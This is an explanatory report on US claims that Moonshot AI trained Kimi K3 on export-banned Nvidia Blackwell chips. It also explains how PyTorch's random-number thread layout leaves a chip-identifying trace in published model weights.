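# Nvidia Blackwell traces in Moonshot AI's models and the US government's claims about its chips

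## The chips, the companies and the export ban

Moonshot AI, a Beijing company, makes the Kimi family of language models. On 22 July 2026 Michael Kratsios, the White House's technology adviser, wrote on X that Moonshot had acquired servers containing Nvidia's GB300, a chip the US government keeps out of China, and had used other GB300s in Thailand (the official claim). On 12 November the researcher Will DePue published Unemployment Labs' *Top Chinese Frontier AI Models Carry the Fingerprint of Export-Controlled NVIDIA Blackwell* (the report), which traces Moonshot's largest model, Kimi K3, to a small group of chips that includes the GB300. Kratsios published no technical evidence. The report provides some that outsiders can check, but a pattern in a model's numbers can point only to a type of chip, not to its owner or location.

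### The people and companies

Yang Zhilin, who had worked at Google Brain and Meta, founded Moonshot in March 2023 with Zhou Xinyu and Wu Yuxin, whom he knew from Tsinghua University. The company has about 300 employees, and its investors include Alibaba and Tencent. A funding round at the end of July 2026 valued it at $35 billion. Its chatbot and the models behind it are called Kimi, which is also Yang's English nickname. K2 came out in July 2025, K2.5 in January 2026, K3 in July and K3.1-Pro in the autumn.

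K3, the model at the centre of the dispute, has 2.8 trillion parameters (the numbers that make up a model), against one trillion for K2. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026) places it very near the best American models at its release, second only to Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 on AA-Briefcase, a test of office work done by AI agents, and ahead of Claude Opus 4.8 on a similar test. The same paper contrasts K3 with R1, the model with which the Chinese company DeepSeek startled investors in January 2025. Commentators put R1's low cost down partly to clever engineering by people who could not get the best chips. That explanation fits K3 less easily, because K3 uses 104 billion parameters for each token (a word or piece of a word) it processes, while R1 uses 37 billion, so K3 needs nearly three times as much arithmetic per token. Moonshot also did not sell K3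 at a discount.

Moonshot announced K3 on 16 July and made its parameters public on 26 July, according to *The Capability Convergence Hypothesis* (2026), a paper that catalogues the designs of large models. Kratsios posted on 22 July, before the parameters were public, so he can't have been relying on an analysis of K3's published files.

Kratsios directs the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, as Stan reported in *White House* (2026). The office advises the president but doesn't license exports, which is the job of the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), a Commerce Department agency. His post was therefore a senior official's public accusation, not the finding of an enforcement case.

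DePue joined OpenAI through its residency programme and worked on Sora, its video generator, according to Analytics India Magazine's *Meet the College Dropout Who Helped OpenAI Build Sora*, a profile written when he had just turned 21. After a long break, he returned to start a team on what he called an "incredibly high-risk bet" that might lead to superintelligence, according to Telecom Live's *OpenAI engineer who worked on Sora AI model*. He had evidently left again by November 2026, since *DeepSeek i Kimi na układach Blackwell* (2026), in the Polish computer magazine PC Format, calls him a former employee. He published the report under the name Unemployment Labs, which Tom's Hardware's *Researchers allege DeepSeek, Kimi, and other Chinese AI models were trained* calls "an independent research outfit". He is the report's only listed author.

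DePue used to work for one of Moonshot's American rivals, so he may be biased. That would be a serious concern if readers had to take his word, but mostly they don't. He wrote that he had used no leaks or inside information, and Jones (2026), in *DeepSeek Blackwell Claim*, notes that he released extracts from five models and scripts for replaying the comparisons. Jones adds, fairly, that releasing code is not the same as having someone else replicate the result.

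DePue found the same kind of trace in models from four companies: Moonshot, DeepSeek, MiniMax (another Chinese model developer) and Ant Group, the company behind the payment service Alipay and the Ling models.

### Open weights

DePue could do this work because all four companies publish their models' weights. Weights (for present purposes, the same as parameters) are the numbers in the very large tables that make up a finished language model. A fairly short program multiplies them with numbers that represent the user's text. OpenAI and Anthropic keep the weights of their leading models on their own servers, so outsiders can only send in questions and read the answers. If a model has open weights, meaning its developer has published them, anyone can download and run it.

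A developer can release an "open" model by publishing only the files that hold the finished model, without the training data, the training program or any account of the machines it used. Open models can also come with conditions, and Moonshot's licence for K3 requires large hosting businesses to share revenue with the company. Developers are often silent about hardware in particular. Hugging Face, which hosts much of the world's open-weight AI, found no public sign of the training chips for more than 40% of the models it analysed in *AI hardware choices are highly variable and sparsely disclosed*.

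Moonshot was more forthcoming in the past, disclosing that it had used H800s, an older Nvidia chip, for K2 and K2.5. DeepSeek did the same for its V3 model. Investigators can use these disclosures to test a method on models whose hardware is known before applying it to models whose hardware is unknown.

### Initialization and training

The weights of a finished model have a history with two stages, and much of the later argument turns on keeping them apart.

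The first step is initialization, in which software creates the tables and fills them with small pseudorandom values before the model is trained on any text. The values have to differ because parts of the model that started out identical would receive identical corrections and never learn separate things. They are called pseudorandom because a formula generates them from one number, the seed, which the programmer supplies. The same seed on the same hardware and software produces the same values again.

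The program then trains the model by running a batch of text through it and having it predict each next token. The program measures how wrong the predictions were, works out which way to move each weight to make them slightly less wrong, and moves it. It repeats this on trillions of tokens. The model's knowledge comes from this stage, and the starting values contain none. DePue found that a recognisable remnant of those values survives in some places, though one might expect training to wipe them out.

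The two stages are nowhere near each other in cost. A common rule of thumb, which Unemployment Labs also uses, puts the arithmetic in a training run at

6 × (active parameters) × (training tokens),

where the active parameters are those that the model uses for any one token. Two of the six operations go into making the prediction and four into working out the corrections. K2 has 32 billion active parameters, and Moonshot trained it on 15.5 trillion tokens, so the run took about 3 × 10²⁴ operations. To initialize K2, by contrast, a computer has to produce one trillion pseudorandom values. Even at a generous hundred operations for each value that makes 10¹⁴, or about thirty billion times less.

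Training a model of this class occupies a data centre for weeks or months (DeepSeek reported using 2,048 chips for V3), while a single machine could do the initialization in very little time. A company could use different hardware for the two steps. Normally it uses the same hardware, because the training program sets the starting values as its first step, on the machines that will do the training. But a trace left at initialization is direct evidence only about that first step. Unemployment Labs concludes that the trace supports the inference that Blackwell chips also did the training, but does not prove it.

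### Hopper and Blackwell

The chips are graphics processing units, or GPUs. Nvidia first designed them to draw three-dimensional scenes, but they also suit training language models, because both jobs consist of many small calculations done side by side. Each GPU contains more than a hundred processor cores that Nvidia calls streaming multiprocessors, or SMs. Nvidia leaves some of the cores on each chip switched off, partly so that it can sell chips with small manufacturing defects. The number left active differs from one product to another, which makes it possible to tell the chips in this case apart.

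| Generation | Chips | Active SMs |
|---|---|---|
| Hopper | H100 (the SXM version, for large servers), H200, H800 | 132 |
| Blackwell | B200, B300 | 148 |
| Blackwell | GB200, GB300 | 152 |

Hopper, the generation before Blackwell, includes the H100, H800 and H200. After the US government restricted the H100 in 2022, Nvidia made the H800 for Chinese customers, a version of the H100 with slower connections between chips. The government restricted the H800 too in 2023. The H200 came later and has more and faster memory than the other two.

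Blackwell is the generation after Hopper, and Nvidia sells it to data centres mainly in two forms. The B200 and B300 come on boards of eight, which server makers combine with ordinary processors from other companies. The GB200 and GB300 come attached to Nvidia's own Grace processor (hence the G), usually in a rack where 72 GPUs work almost as one machine. In both forms, the 300 is a later, more powerful version of the 200 with the same number of active cores, so DePue's method cannot distinguish a GB300 from a GB200. Kratsios named the GB300 specifically, but the weights can show at most that the chip was either a GB200 or a GB300.

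By Nvidia's specifications, a B200, which is a Blackwell chip, performs about 4.5 quadrillion operations per second on 8-bit numbers, a compact format that developers can use for much of training. An H200, the strongest Hopper chip, performs about 2 quadrillion. Real training runs reach only part of that speed. At the 35% that Unemployment Labs assumes, and with all the arithmetic in 8 bits, a thousand H200s would need about 50 days for a run the size of K2's, and a thousand B200s about 22. K3 uses just over three times as many active parameters as K2, so training it on the same amount of text would take roughly 160 days on the H200s and 70 on the B200s. These rough estimates leave out the faster connections in the Blackwell racks, which matter a good deal for a model too large to fit on a few chips. A company that has only H200s can still train a large model, but it needs more than twice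 as many chips or finishes months later. A few months is roughly the gap between the leading models and the ones behind them.

A Chinese company could avoid Nvidia altogether by using chips from Huawei or another domestic maker, and some do. Z.ai, a Beijing developer, says it trained an image generator entirely on Chinese chips. The research organisation Epoch AI studied the industry's job advertisements in *What we learned from 1604 Chinese AI job postings* (2026). Its best guess from this indirect evidence is that Chinese developers often use domestic chips to run finished models but rarely for the main training of large ones. Poe Zhao, who writes about Chinese technology, explained in an article carried by China Money Network in November 2026 that training on Chinese chips usually takes more time and engineering. If Epoch AI is right, that would explain why a company in Moonshot's position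 might go to some trouble to get Blackwell chips.

### The export ban

A company needs a licence from the US government to ship Blackwell chips to China, and according to Unemployment Labs no such licence has been reported. In practice this amounts to a ban, and China Money Network describes it as one, covering both Blackwell and its successor, Rubin. The US government's stated reason is national security, since advanced AI has military uses. It had also banned the H200, a Hopper chip, but loosened that restriction in 2026 in return for 25% of the sales. Few H200s may have been shipped since then, because American conditions have complicated the approvals and the Chinese government is reportedly reluctant to see its companies buy them. A Chinese developer in 2026 might therefore have obtained a Hopper chip through a lawful sale, whereas a Blackwell chip in China would need a licence that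 nobody has reported. Chips that stay outside China, whether held by a foreign subsidiary or in a data centre that rents out computing time, raise separate legal questions. In late November, *Jensen Huang is back* (Kok, Yew and Ng, 2026) reported new US rules that will curb Chinese access to overseas data centres too.

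## What US officials said about Moonshot's chips

Kratsios posted on 22 July, six days after Moonshot announced K3. Most of what reporters quoted from the post is about distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of a stronger one. They quoted one sentence about chips, in which he wrote that Moonshot had "acquired GB300-equipped servers and has accessed GB300s in Thailand". Quartz (2026) also quoted the words that followed, "likely to train its AI models".

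News reports tended to run several allegations together. Taken apart, they are:

- Moonshot acquired servers containing GB300 chips.
- Moonshot accessed GB300s in Thailand.
- Moonshot likely used these chips for training.
- Moonshot broke US export rules.
- Moonshot distilled Anthropic's Fable model to develop K3.

Someone who proved one of these would not have proved the others, and Kratsios did not put them all with the same confidence.

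### The wording of the post

Kratsios gave no number, date, seller or location for the servers he said Moonshot had acquired. He would have been right even if Moonshot had acquired only one 72-chip rack. But if a thousand B200s could train K3 in about 70 days, as estimated earlier, 72 of them would have needed more than two and a half years. A GB300 is more powerful than a B200, but not by enough to matter here. Moonshot could therefore have owned GB300 servers without having nearly enough of them to train K3.

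"Accessed" is a weaker word than "acquired", and the difference matters legally. A company can access a chip by renting computing time in someone else's data centre, without owning the chip. Tom's Hardware's *China's Moonshot AI reportedly used Nvidia Blackwell chips for training Kimi K3* takes Kratsios to mean that Moonshot had purchased some Blackwell systems and rented time in foreign cloud data centres. That is a sensible reading, but Kratsios did not use the words "purchased" or "rented". The summary above Quartz's article had Moonshot acquiring the servers in Thailand, but the sentence Quartz quoted places only the accessed chips there, and the acquired servers could be anywhere.

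Kratsios hedged his claim about training. He wrote "likely" and referred to "its AI models" without naming K3. He probably meant K3, since it was the reason for the post, but his claim would still be true if Moonshot had used the chips only for another model. Coverage soon dropped both qualifications. Thairath Online, a Thai news site, left out "likely" when it reported that he had accused Moonshot of using the chips in Thailand to train models. OODA Loop later wrote that Kratsios had "stated that Moonshot trained K3 at a data center in Thailand".

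It is less clear that Kratsios accused Moonshot of breaking export rules. Stan reported that charge as part of the accusation, but in her own words, and he does not make it in any of the sentences that she or Quartz quoted. Whether Moonshot broke the rules depends on who shipped the chips, where to, and under what licence, and he described none of these.

### The basis he gave

Kratsios wrote in English, "We have information that Moonshot AI distilled Anthropic's Fable", according to SiliconANGLE's *Senior White House official accuses Moonshot AI of copying* (2026). Some accounts gave the impression that he was disclosing American intelligence. TechNews' *Kimi K3 遭白宮官員點名，蒸餾 Fable 並違規使用 GB300 訓練* (2026), a Taiwanese report, has him citing 情資, a word for intelligence. "Information" could mean a spy agency's intercepts, but it could equally mean a customs record, a tip from a former employee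 or usage logs from an American company. The quoted sentence is also about distillation, not chips. Neither Stan nor Quartz quoted any basis for what he wrote about the chips, and neither mentioned an invoice, a shipping record, a serial number or the name of a data centre in Thailand.

Stan also reports, in an article ChinaTechNews republished as *Moonshot used banned Nvidia chips for Kimi K3* (2026), that the administration had been examining whether companies used a loophole to ship advanced chips to Chinese subsidiaries abroad. A memo in May had reaffirmed the ban on selling Blackwell chips to Chinese companies. Kratsios may have drawn on that work, though he didn't say so. He may also have had evidence that he withheld to protect a source, as governments sometimes do, but readers in July had to take his claim on trust.

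Kratsios also presented no evidence for his claim of distillation, that Fable's outputs had gone into K3, as Chow (2026) pointed out in *Trump tech official accuses China's Moonshot AI of stealing from Anthropic*. He wrote that Moonshot had built an internal platform that let it switch between ways of reaching American models to avoid detection. Several AI experts called the accusation "political" or "reckless" and noted that copyright does not cover a model's output, according to Shen (2026), in *AI experts blast US claims of 'IP theft' by Moonshot's Kimi K3*. Randy Xian, a Moonshot employee, joked that Fable went public on 1 July and K3 on 15 July, so his company must have trained a frontier model in 15 days. But the US government had withdrawn Fable about a month before K3's launch, according to AsiaOne's *China's Moonshot unveils world's largest open AI model* (2026), so some people evidently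 had it before July, which weakens his argument.

### What officials and reporters added

Other officials spoke that week, mostly about intellectual property. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had said on Fox Business the day before the post that the government could sanction foreign models that steal from American companies. Thairath Online also reported that he was considering putting Moonshot on a trade blacklist. Shen reported that Jacob Helberg, an under secretary of state, called the alleged distillation "a heist of invaluable American Intellectual Property". In April, the State Department had told embassies worldwide to draw attention to such theft by Chinese AI companies, and had named Moonshot among them, according to a cable that Reuters saw and Quartz described. These statements show that the administration broadly supported Kratsios, but they add no evidence about servers.

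While a White House adviser asserted that Moonshot had the chips, a BIS spokesperson told The Information, a technology news site, that the agency was still formally investigating whether Chinese companies like Moonshot were getting access to advanced American AI chips. An administration official told the same outlet that talks about putting Moonshot on the entity list, which restricts a foreign company's access to American technology, were only preliminary.

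Three people with knowledge of the matter told The Information that Moonshot had trained K3 on Nvidia chips, including Blackwells. The outlet wrote that this confirmed part of Kratsios's post. Its sources were more definite than he was about training, since they named K3 and did not say "likely", but they referred to Blackwell chips in general, not the GB300. The word "including" also leaves open whether Moonshot used older chips in the same training run. Because the sources were anonymous, readers can't tell how they knew this or whether they were connected to Kratsios's own sources.

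According to Tom's Hardware's summary of the story, Moonshot turned to two Chinese companies with Blackwell chips in their data centres. Neither had enough for K3, so Moonshot had to work out how to connect eight-chip Blackwell servers, including servers in different data centres. This is an awkward way to train a model because the chips have to keep exchanging the corrections they compute, and slow connections delay training. A company that could get all its chips in one building would normally do that.

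This account does not fit the official claim very well. Eight-chip servers suggest the B200 or B300, not the GB300. The chips were in Chinese companies' data centres despite American export controls and Chinese import restrictions, which suggests they were in China, not Thailand. Perhaps Moonshot used several sets of machines, and Kratsios and The Information's sources knew about different ones. Perhaps one side had the chip type wrong. The B300 and GB300 have different numbers of active SMs, so K3's weights might provide some evidence about the chip type.

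Two of The Information's sources said Moonshot was looking for more Blackwells to prepare for later models such as Kimi K4, which it planned to make significantly larger than K3. To run K3, rather than train it, the company reportedly relied on the H20, an older chip that Nvidia makes for the Chinese market. Tom's Hardware noted that neither US nor Chinese rules blocked the H20. Moonshot recommended at least 64 H20s to run the model. It soon ran out of capacity and put new subscribers on a waiting list. A researcher at a large Chinese technology company said Chinese chips were not an easy substitute because they were a generation or two behind Nvidia's, orders were backed up for months, and training a frontier model on them was difficult or impossible.

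Bloomberg soon published a rival account, according to Asia Tech Review's *Alibaba, Moonshot and the US government squabble over what trained Kimi K3*. Bloomberg reported that Moonshot had trained K3 on a cluster of 20,000 Nvidia chips, apparently in Thailand, supplied by Alibaba, a Moonshot investor. Several people close to Moonshot said these were H200s, the Hopper chip that Chinese companies can now buy in limited numbers. Alibaba denied that they were H200s and confirmed only that it had rented some Nvidia capacity to Moonshot. Another person, familiar with how Moonshot obtains its chips, said the company had a channel for getting Blackwells but did not say whether it bought or rented them.

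People close to Moonshot had a reason to prefer the H200 account because it is less incriminating. Still, if the cluster was as large as Bloomberg reported, Moonshot had enough computing power to train K3 without Blackwell chips. If a thousand H200s needed 160 days to train K3 on as much text as K2, then 20,000 would need about eight days, and would finish within six weeks even with five times as much text.

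*Documents show Moonshot AI renting Nvidia B300 servers in China* (Stan, 2026) describes financing papers, seen by Bloomberg, for a deal under which Moonshot would rent 32 servers with B300 chips in the western Chinese city of Qingyang. Moonshot disputes the papers. Even if they are accurate, they don't prove the official claim, because Moonshot signed the deal in August, after both the post and K3's release, and for a different chip. They fit better with The Information's report that the company was looking for more Blackwells.

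### The earlier claim about DeepSeek

The administration had made a very similar accusation against DeepSeek five months before. On 23 February 2026 an unnamed senior official said that DeepSeek had trained its forthcoming model on Blackwell chips, according to Reuters' *China's DeepSeek trained AI model on Nvidia's best chip despite US ban* (2026). The official thought the chips were probably in DeepSeek's data centre in Inner Mongolia, in northern China, and that DeepSeek had probably used distillation as well. The official would not say how the government knew this or how DeepSeek had obtained the chips. Reuters wrote that this could violate export controls, which was more cautious than much of the July coverage of Moonshot.

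Reuters quoted two people who had worked on the National Security Council under President Biden, and both treated the matter as settled. Chris McGuire spoke of Chinese companies "brazenly violating" export controls, and Saif Khan of their reliance on "smuggled Blackwells". Neither offered new evidence in his quoted remarks. The Information had reported earlier that DeepSeek was smuggling chips to train its next model, so the official's statement was not the only such claim, but outsiders could not question The Information's sources either.

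The official also said that the US government expected DeepSeek to remove technical indicators that might reveal its use of American chips. Reuters did not specify what these were. Some possible indicators would be easy to remove, such as a line in a technical paper, a chip's name in a settings file, or code written for one type of chip. The remnant of starting values that DePue later found in DeepSeek's models would be harder to remove, because it is in the weights and a developer would first have to know it was there. If his analysis is right, DeepSeek either did not know about the remnant or did not bother to remove it.

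DePue's finding about DeepSeek weakens, in hindsight, one reason to doubt the administration's claims about Moonshot. In July, a reader could reasonably have been suspicious because the same administration had accused DeepSeek, another successful Chinese company, of the same two things, and had not published evidence in either case. The finding does not confirm details such as those about Inner Mongolia or Thailand.

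### What outsiders could check in July

K3's weights were still unpublished on the day of the post, so outsiders could use the model but not inspect it or run it themselves, as Axios' *China's open-weight Kimi model stuns AI world with frontier-level results* (2026) had noted at the launch. They could see the text it produced and how quickly the text arrived. The speed depends on the chips that run the model, not the ones that trained it, and nobody had shown how to identify the training chips from the text.

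After the weights were released, anyone with enough storage could download the files in which DePue later found the trace. But the public couldn't use those files to check most of what Kratsios had alleged, because the evidence needed for that was private.

| Allegation | What would settle it | Could outsiders check it in July? |
|---|---|---|
| Moonshot acquired GB300 servers | Invoices, delivery records, serial numbers | No |
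| Moonshot accessed GB300s in Thailand | A data centre's contracts and usage logs | No |
| Moonshot used them for training | Training logs; traces in the weights could help | Only the weights, and only from late July |
| Moonshot broke US export rules | Records of who owned and shipped the chips, and any licences | No; BIS was still investigating |
| Moonshot distilled Fable | Anthropic's usage logs, Moonshot's training data | No |

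If the starting values of K3's weights had pointed to a Hopper chip such as the H200, they would have supported the account that people close to Moonshot gave Bloomberg, rather than Kratsios's claim. That would not have cleared the company, but it would have left the official claim without physical evidence.

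## How a chip leaves a trace in a model's starting values

In PyTorch, the software most AI developers use to build and train models, the same seed fills a small table with the same values on any chip, but the arrangement of values in a large table can differ between chips. To fill a large table, a chip divides the work among as many parallel workers as it can run at once, and that number depends on how many SMs it has. The pseudorandom generator is a formula, so each worker produces the same numbers on every chip, but where it puts them depends on the number of workers, and DePue's method relies on this difference.

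### The seed and the generator

PyTorch uses a random-number generator called Philox on Nvidia chips. *Attacks and Remedies for Randomness in AI* (Alich, Eisenbarth and colleagues, 2025) lists it among the most widely deployed generators in AI. Many older generators compute each number from the one before, so the simplest way to reach the millionth is to compute all the earlier ones first. That would be slow on a chip with hundreds of thousands of threads. Philox can compute any number directly from the seed and the number's position in the sequence.

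The address is a 128-bit counter. One part identifies the worker, and the other gives the position in that worker's sequence. Philox splits the counter into four 32-bit numbers and scrambles them in ten rounds. Each round multiplies two of the numbers by fixed constants, mixes the results with the other two and with numbers derived from the seed, and changes the order. The final four numbers have no visible relation to the counter, but the same seed and address always produce the same four.

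PyTorch then converts these raw numbers into the kind of values the developer asked for. For a language model, these usually follow a bell curve centred on zero, and PyTorch multiplies them by a small scale that the developer chooses. With a scale of 0.02, a draw of 1.5 becomes a starting weight of 0.03. Not knowing the scale hardly hinders an investigator, because multiplying every value in the table by the same number doesn't change the pattern of high and low values.

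PyTorch's documentation describes the generator's state as essentially just two 64-bit whole numbers, a seed and a position in the stream. A developer can set the seed with one command, which works for both ordinary processors and Nvidia chips, according to PyTorch's guide to reproducibility. People tend to choose a memorable number, such as 42. The software can also pick a seed from the clock or from a source of randomness in the computer. Such a seed would be much harder to guess, which matters here because DePue had to find each model's seed by searching.

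Philox is a poor way to keep secrets. Alich and colleagues showed that attackers can break generators of this kind with little computation. This normally doesn't matter to model developers, who use a known seed so that they can repeat an experiment.

### How many threads a chip uses

Programmers call the parallel workers threads. Drawing on DePue's account, Owen (2026) explains in *What the Blackwell fingerprint in Chinese AI models means* that PyTorch uses 2,048 threads per SM for a large enough table. That is the most one SM on these chips can hold at a time.

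Anyone can check this figure, because PyTorch's code is public. PyTorch's *rng_prims.py*, a file in version 2.6, repeats the calculation that the main program uses. PyTorch sends out threads in blocks of 256. For a table of N values, on a chip with S active SMs that can each hold M threads, the total number of threads is

T = 256 × min(⌈N/256⌉, S × ⌊M/256⌋),

where ⌈ ⌉ means rounding up to a whole number and ⌊ ⌋ means rounding down. If the table is small, the first term is the smaller one, and PyTorch starts enough threads for every value to have its own. If the table is large, the chip's capacity sets the limit. With M = 2,048, eight blocks fit on each SM, so T = 2,048 × S. The three groups of chips in this case therefore have these thread layouts:

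| Chips | Active SMs | Threads (T) |
|---|---|---|
| H100 SXM, H200, H800 | 132 | 270,336 |
| B200, B300 | 148 | 303,104 |
| GB200, GB300 | 152 | 311,296 |

The calculation uses nothing else about the chip, so a B300's extra memory and speed make no difference.

### Where each number lands

Owen explains the next step with a row of empty boxes and a team of writers, each holding a fixed list of numbers. With 48 writers, the first fills boxes 1, 49 and 97. With 40, the same writer with the same list fills boxes 1, 41 and 81. In DePue's simplified version of this example, only 6% of the values end up in the same box after the change.

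PyTorch counts from 0, and so does the exact rule. If T threads fill a table, draw j of thread t lands at

position = t + jT.

The rule follows from the loop in PyTorch's C++ code. Each thread calls Philox and gets four numbers. It writes the first at the position equal to its own thread number and each of the other three T places after the one before. It then moves on another T places and repeats the process until it passes the end of the table. PyTorch uses the same routine for bell-curve values, values spread evenly over a range and several other distributions, so the placement does not depend on which of these the developer chose.

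To find out which draw a position holds, divide the position by T. The whole part of the answer is the draw and the remainder is the thread. For position 1,000,000 on a Hopper chip, three times 270,336 is 811,008, which leaves 188,992. The position therefore holds draw 3 of thread 188,992. The same sum for other positions and chips gives:

| Position | Hopper (132 SMs) | B200 or B300 (148 SMs) | GB200 or GB300 (152 SMs) |
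|---|---|---|---|
| 200,000 | thread 200,000, draw 0 | thread 200,000, draw 0 | thread 200,000, draw 0 |
| 280,000 | thread 9,664, draw 1 | thread 280,000, draw 0 | thread 280,000, draw 0 |
| 305,000 | thread 34,664, draw 1 | thread 1,896, draw 1 | thread 305,000, draw 0 |
| 1,000,000 | thread 188,992, draw 3 | thread 90,688, draw 3 | thread 66,112, draw 3 |
| 10,000,000 | thread 267,904, draw 36 | thread 300,672, draw 32 | thread 38,528, draw 32 |

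Philox produces unrelated numbers for different addresses, so the three chips put three unrelated values at position 1,000,000. They put the same value at position 200,000, because every chip has at least 270,336 threads and reaches that position before any thread makes a second draw.

One component of a large model might plausibly be a table with 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, which PyTorch fills row by row. The first 66 rows are identical on all three kinds of chip. In the next eight rows, Hopper differs from Blackwell, but the two kinds of Blackwell chip still match. In the remaining rows, all three differ. They cannot match again later, because two values of T put the same draw of the same thread at the same position only if jT is the same for both, which happens only when j is 0. About 98% of this table therefore differs between Hopper and Blackwell. A table with fewer than 270,336 values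 would be the same on all three, which is why DePue needed large blocks of weights.

A model contains many tables, and PyTorch doesn't go back to the start of the stream for each one. After filling the 4,096-by-4,096 table, it moves every thread's stream on by 64 draws on a Hopper chip but by 56 on either kind of Blackwell chip. If the next table is small, it will therefore hold different values on Hopper and Blackwell. An investigator still can't identify the chip from the small table alone, because a different set of earlier tables could have moved the stream to the same point.

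A PyTorch user ran into this rule by accident. In a forum question, *Why is torch.rand different on different devices for big indices*, the user described generating a million pseudorandom numbers from the same seed on three Nvidia chips: a 3090 (a graphics card for gamers), an A100 (the data-centre generation before Hopper) and an H100. All three agreed up to position 125,952, where the 3090 gave 0.5954 and then 0.2597, while the other two gave 0.4867 and 0.9688. The A100 and H100 kept agreeing until position 221,184, where the A100 gave the same 0.5954 and 0.2597 that the 3090 had given earlier.

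This is what the rule predicts. A 3090 has 82 SMs that hold 1,536 threads each, for a total of 125,952. An A100 has 108 that hold 2,048 each, for a total of 221,184. Each chip reaches draw 1 of thread 0 at the position equal to its total, and the same pair of values appeared at both positions. The H100 still had unused threads at position 221,184 and gave a different pair. By the rule, 0.5954 should appear on an H100 SXM at position 270,336, but the user did not print the value there.

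The exchange also makes it hard to argue that DePue chose a rule to suit his findings, since the user was only trying to get the same numbers on different machines. The reply said that the behaviour was expected and that PyTorch doesn't guarantee reproducible results across different setups. The layout is a side effect of keeping every SM busy, and nobody designed it to identify chips.

### Why training does not erase the pattern

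The rule describes a table before training, which then corrects most of the weights many thousands of times.

Some weights hardly change during training. A language model has a table with one row of numbers for each token in its vocabulary, which the model looks up when the token appears in the input. The training program calculates a correction for a row only if its token appeared in the text just processed. Vocabularies usually contain some tokens that never appear, because developers keep spare entries for later use or round the table up to a convenient size. Owen reports that the weights for these unused tokens keep their starting values almost exactly. A model with 100 unused tokens and 7,000 numbers per row would contain 700,000 of these values.

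Even these rows may change during training. Many training programs apply weight decay, which shrinks weights by a tiny proportion at every step to stop them from growing too large. If the developer applies it to this table, the unused rows shrink too. But every number in a row shrinks in the same proportion, so the pattern survives, just as it does when the developer changes the scale. Models also often have a second table, which they use to score each token as a possible next word. The rows for unused tokens in that table do change, because the program keeps training the model not to predict those tokens.

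All the other weights keep only what DePue calls a "weak but measurable relationship" to their starting values. To see why anything remains, it helps to write a finished weight as

finished weight = c × starting value + learned part,

where c is the fraction of the starting value that weight decay has left. The corrections add to a weight, and they have no particular tendency to cancel out the random number it began with. Weight decay does wear that number down, though not to nothing. If each step shrinks a weight by 0.002%, for example, then c is still about 14% after 100,000 steps. The learned part can be much larger than what remains of the starting value, so nobody could read the starting value off a single finished weight.

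With millions of weights, however, a very faint relationship becomes visible. The standard measure is the correlation r, which is 1 if two lists of numbers rise and fall together perfectly and close to 0 if they are unrelated. By chance alone, two unrelated lists of N numbers typically have a correlation of about 1/√N. A real correlation r therefore stands about

r × √N

standard deviations, or sigma, above chance. The 4,096-by-4,096 table has 16.8 million values, and the square root of that is 4,096. Suppose the learned part is a hundred times as large as the remnant of the starting values. Then r is about 0.01, which would look like nothing on a graph, but the match stands 41 sigma above chance. In most sciences five is plenty.

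The same arithmetic shows why the thread layout is detectable. Suppose a GB200 filled this table and someone compares the finished weights with numbers generated from the right seed but the Hopper layout. Only the first 66 of the 4,096 rows line up. Every other weight is paired with an unrelated number, so the match drops from 41 sigma to less than one, which is practically no match.

These figures are illustrative, and researchers have to measure how much of the starting values survives in a real model. Others had already found that the random start has lasting effects. Li, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *Transformers Are Born Biased*, studied transformers, the design behind nearly all current language models. They fed random strings of tokens to untrained models and recorded which token each model predicted next. With a vocabulary of about 50,000, an unbiased model would predict any given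 token about 0.002% of the time, but a model with 1.2 billion parameters predicted one token in up to 10.2% of cases. The most frequently predicted token changed with the seed. It was token 23,062 with seed 42 and token 20,694 with seed 43, whatever the length of the string.

Li and colleagues found that such biases last through training, and used them to tell apart models that had the same design and training and differed only in their random starting values. Among untrained models, the bias was much weaker in a small model based on Meta's LLaMA-2 than in the other designs they tried. The token it predicted most often changed with the length of the string and never reached 0.1% of predictions, though its share was still higher than an even spread would give.

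*SeedPrints* (2025) reports better results for designs of that kind. It describes biases that stay "stable and measurable throughout training" in models similar to LLaMA and to Alibaba's Qwen, and a test that can distinguish models by their seeds. A later version of the paper says existing ways of identifying a model's origins are unreliable during its main training because they depend on features that appear only after much of that training. The method is largely the same as the one Li and colleagues use, so neither paper independently confirms the other.

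This research only partly supports DePue's premise. A model computes its predictions from its weights, so if a bias from the random start still affects the predictions, the weights must retain some effect of the start. But that effect could be spread across the whole model without leaving any individual weight noticeably closer to its starting value. DePue's argument requires the weights to stay correlated with their starting values, position by position, because only the positions reveal the layout. The best evidence for that correlation comes from his own comparisons with published models.

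### What the layout cannot show

Chips with the same number of threads produce the same layout. As Unemployment Labs points out, a Hopper trace could come from an H800, an H100 SXM or an H200, so it can't show whether a sale was lawful. Chips sold under the same name can also produce different layouts. The H100 card for ordinary server slots has 114 active SMs, which would give 233,472 threads and a different layout from the H100 SXM.

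The trace gives the total number of threads, not the number of SMs, so a chip with fewer threads on each of more SMs could leave the same trace. Many of Nvidia's graphics cards, including the 3090, hold 1,536 threads per SM, and one with 176 SMs would have the same total as the Hopper chips. No such card could match either group of Blackwell chips, because neither of their totals (303,104 and 311,296) is a multiple of 1,536. The only real alternative that Unemployment Labs found is an AMD chip configured in an unusual way.

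The rule also depends on the software. PyTorch doesn't use Philox on ordinary processors, according to an error message in its code, so weights initialized on one would carry no trace of a GPU. JAX, Google's alternative to PyTorch, normally produces the same values from the same seed on any hardware. Other libraries give each group of threads its own unbroken stretch of the table to fill. A developer could also write a custom routine or use a version of PyTorch with a different rule. In all these cases, an investigator who assumed the standard rule would most likely find no match, rather than a false match to Blackwell.

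Large models add a practical difficulty because developers often split a table among several chips, each of which fills its own piece. The rule then uses positions within each piece rather than within the published table, so an investigator has to work out where the pieces begin. PyTorch also divides very large tables and applies the rule to each part separately.

If a company trains an existing model further, the new model inherits what remains of the old starting values, so a trace can be older than the model that carries it. If the original model was initialized on Hopper chips and the company switched to Blackwell chips for the additional training, the inherited weights would still show a Hopper layout.

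Now that DePue has published the method, a developer could easily defeat it by initializing a model on an ordinary processor and then training it on any chips. A developer could also fake a trace, since a short program can put numbers where a GB200 would have put them without using one. But a Chinese company would have had no obvious reason to incriminate itself this way, especially before anyone was known to be looking for traces.

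## How the chip is recovered from published weights, and how the method was tested

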